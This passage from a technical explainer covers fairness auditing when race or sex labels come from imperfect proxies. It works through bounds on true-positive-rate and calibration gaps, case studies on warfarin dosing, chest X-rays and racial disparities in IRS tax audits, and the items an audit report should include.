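The second case study, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, had much better proxies. The right dose varies widely between patients. Kallus and colleagues used data on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose best dose doctors had found over several weeks. They trained a model to recommend either a high dose, above 35 mg a week, or a low one. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one.

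Variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, help predict both a patient's race and the right dose. With these variants as the proxy for race, the whole range of possible differences in true positive rate between Asian patients and everyone else lay below zero, so the model missed a larger share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose. Patients' other medications were a weaker proxy. Neither proxy alone settled whether the true positive rate was higher or lower for Black patients than for everyone else, but using both showed that it was higher. The comparison between White and Black patients stayed unresolved with either proxy or both.

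### Limits based on the proxy's error rate

An auditor may know even less, such as only how many people the proxy mislabels. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, show what parity between proxy groups then guarantees. They compare the people in each true group with the people in the matching proxy group by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If every proxy group's rate equals the overall rate r̄, then for each true group *j*

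$$|r_j-\bar{r}| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(D_j,\tilde{D}_j)$$

where D_j and D̃_j are the distributions of features and outcomes in the true group and the proxy group. The independence condition plays no part. If the two groups are the same size, the distance is at most the share of the true group that the proxy mislabels.

In the example population, each true group differs slightly in size from its proxy group, but a similar argument works. The distance is at most the share of the larger of the two that is not in the smaller, which is 1 − 1,500/2,000 = 25% for group M and 1 − 7,600/8,100 = 6% for group N. A lender with equal approval rates in the two proxy groups could therefore have a true gap of up to 31 points.

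Suppose the lender approves half of each proxy group, including every mislabelled member of N and no mislabelled member of M. The audit then measures no gap, although the lender approves 27.5% of group M and 55.6% of group N, a difference of 28 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also use the distance in training, requiring the fairness constraint to hold for every distribution within that distance of the proxy group's distribution. This guarantees that the true groups satisfy the criterion if the distance is right, but it can be stricter than necessary. Their second method needs the proxy's error rates for each pair of groups and requires the constraint to hold throughout the range derived by Kallus and colleagues.

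Bharti and colleagues get a much tighter limit for equalized odds, but only for very accurate proxies. Suppose a better proxy randomly mislabels 40 members of each group in the example population. About 808 repayers are then in proxy group M and 4,792 in proxy group N, and the observed gap in true positive rates is 19.3 points.

The auditor knows that each proxy group contains 40 outsiders but not who they are. In the worst case, the 40 outsiders in proxy group M are all approved repayers, and the 40 members it is missing are all rejected repayers. Swapping them back lowers M's rate by 40/808, or 5.0 points, and raises N's by 40/4,792, or 0.8 points. The true gap is thus at most 25.1 points, and the opposite assumption shows that it is at least 13.6. When each proxy group has the same number *u* of outsiders, the general formula is

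$$\text{true gap} \;=\; \text{observed gap} \;\pm\; u\left(\frac{1}{n_M}+\frac{1}{n_N}\right)$$

where n_M and n_N are the numbers of repayers in the proxy groups. For false positive rates, the same formula uses the numbers of defaulters. If the errors are uneven, the full formula also adjusts the sizes of the groups.

Bharti and colleagues tested their bounds on chest X-rays from the CheXpert data set. One model predicted whether an image showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image with an error rate of 2.3%. Before any adjustment, the bounds guaranteed only that the abnormality model's true positive rates for men and women differed by no more than about 10 percentage points. Adjusting the model to minimize the worst-case difference lowered this limit to 6 points.

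In the same experiment, the method designed to minimize the worst-case gap left a larger actual gap than post-processing that treated predicted sex as correct, so a smaller worst case does not guarantee a smaller actual gap. Bharti and colleagues argue that an auditor without true labels can't measure the actual gap and can only compare the limits on it.

### Bias and calibration limits

The follow-up paper, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, applies the idea to models that predict probabilities. Multiaccuracy requires a model's predictions to be unbiased on average in every group, and multicalibration requires this separately at each predicted value. Write *f* for the predicted probability and *g* for a variable that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The group's multiaccuracy error is |E[*g*(*f* − Y)]|. Replacing *g* with a proxy changes this error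 by at most

$$\min\left(e,\;\sqrt{e \times \text{MSE}}\right)$$

where *e* is the share of people whom the proxy misclassifies and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The same limit holds for multicalibration error. If the proxy misclassifies 9% of people and the model's MSE is 0.04, for example, the true error is at most 0.06 above the one measured with the proxy. An accurate model leaves less room for hidden bias, so even a mediocre proxy can support a guarantee.

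In a test on California census records, a decision tree predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the groups included combinations of race and sex. The tree's worst-case multicalibration error was 0.21, and recalibrating it for the proxy groups reduced this error to 0.13. On chest X-rays, recalibration reduced the worst-case error from 0.42 to 0.13.

An auditor can learn little about small groups from these limits. The definition averages over the whole population and counts everyone outside the group as zero, so a group's error can never exceed its share of the population. A group that makes up 5% of people would therefore meet a limit of 0.13 even if the model were wrong about every member. To turn a limit into an average bias per member, an auditor has to divide it by the group's share, so a limit of 0.06 becomes 30 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of people.

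### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and used BIFSG to predict whether each taxpayer was Black. The IRS had selected about 780,000 (0.53%) of these returns for audit.

Without further assumptions, the method of Kallus and colleagues couldn't show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others, partly because the audit rate is low. Suppose the IRS audits 0.5% of the people with a given combination of name and neighbourhood. If at least 0.5% of those people are Black and at least 0.5% are not, the audited people could all be Black or all be non-Black.

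Elzayn and colleagues therefore made the same two assumptions as the voter turnout study, applied to audits. The first is that, on average, Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same predicted probability of being Black. The second is that, within each race, taxpayers with a higher predicted probability tend to be audited more often. If both hold, the true gap lies between the probability-weighted estimate of 0.81 percentage points and the regression estimate of 1.34, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

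To check the assumptions, the US Treasury matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race. Both associations were positive (p < 0.01), and voter records from six other states gave similar results. The voters may differ from taxpayers in general, but the range depends only on the signs of the two associations, which should generalize more reliably than exact error rates. Elzayn and colleagues also cite an independent study that found the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidized apartments.

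The assumptions were less secure for some parts of the population. About a fifth of taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the signs were clear and the range was about 2.0 to 2.9 points. Among other taxpayers, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the voter data did not establish the second sign. In North Carolina, the true gap for non-claimants was slightly above the supposed upper limit.

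The IRS does not use race to choose returns, and selection is automated for most claimants of the credit. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among claimants to what the agency looks for. In their simulations, Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants when the search was for overclaimed credits, but less often when it was for the largest total of unpaid tax, including tax on hidden business income.

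### What the audit report should state

Published standards for audit reports only partly cover missing group data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine items to report. Three describe what the audit compared: the candidate models, the rule for choosing among them, and any candidates that make identical predictions. Three help readers judge a reported rate: how much it varies when the audit is rerun with complete labels, how many labels are missing, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. The last three concern who is harmed: gaps between combined groups such as Black women and White men, accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes between runs.

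Tomar supports the list with simulated audits that recommend one of five models trained on US census data. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, which sounds alarming. But rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 54%. (The rerun also drew a new sample of records, so the second figure includes more than the randomness of the algorithms.)

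New York City already requires some of these items by law. Under Local Law 144, bias audits of automated hiring tools must report selection ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by their combinations, along with the number of people whose category is unknown.

None of the nine items covers wrong labels. Tomar hid labels only from the training methods and used the true ones to measure every gap, so the comparison groups contained no errors. An audit based on proxy labels should also report where the labels came from, what data its error rates are based on, and whether those rates apply to the people each criterion counts. For false discovery and false omission rates, it should report each proxy group's approval rate.

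Most importantly, the audit should show how its conclusion depends on what the auditor assumes about the errors. The table does this for the approval gap in the example population, where the true gap is 26 points. The last column covers the variant in which the proxy and the lender's model both use addresses. In both the original example and the variant, the auditor knows the overall makeup of each proxy group.

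| Assumption | Original example | Address-based variant |
|---|---|---|
| None about how errors relate to approval | −10 to +46 points | −1 to +56 points |
| Group N does better on average among people with the same label, and people labelled N do at least as well on average within each true group | 13 to 26 points | 20 to 39 points |
| Label errors are unrelated to approval within each true group | 26 points | 39 points |

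Wastvedt and colleagues' sensitivity analysis would add a row for each assumed error size. Unlike the bottom row, the middle row contains the true gap in both columns, and it still shows that group N has the higher approval rate.
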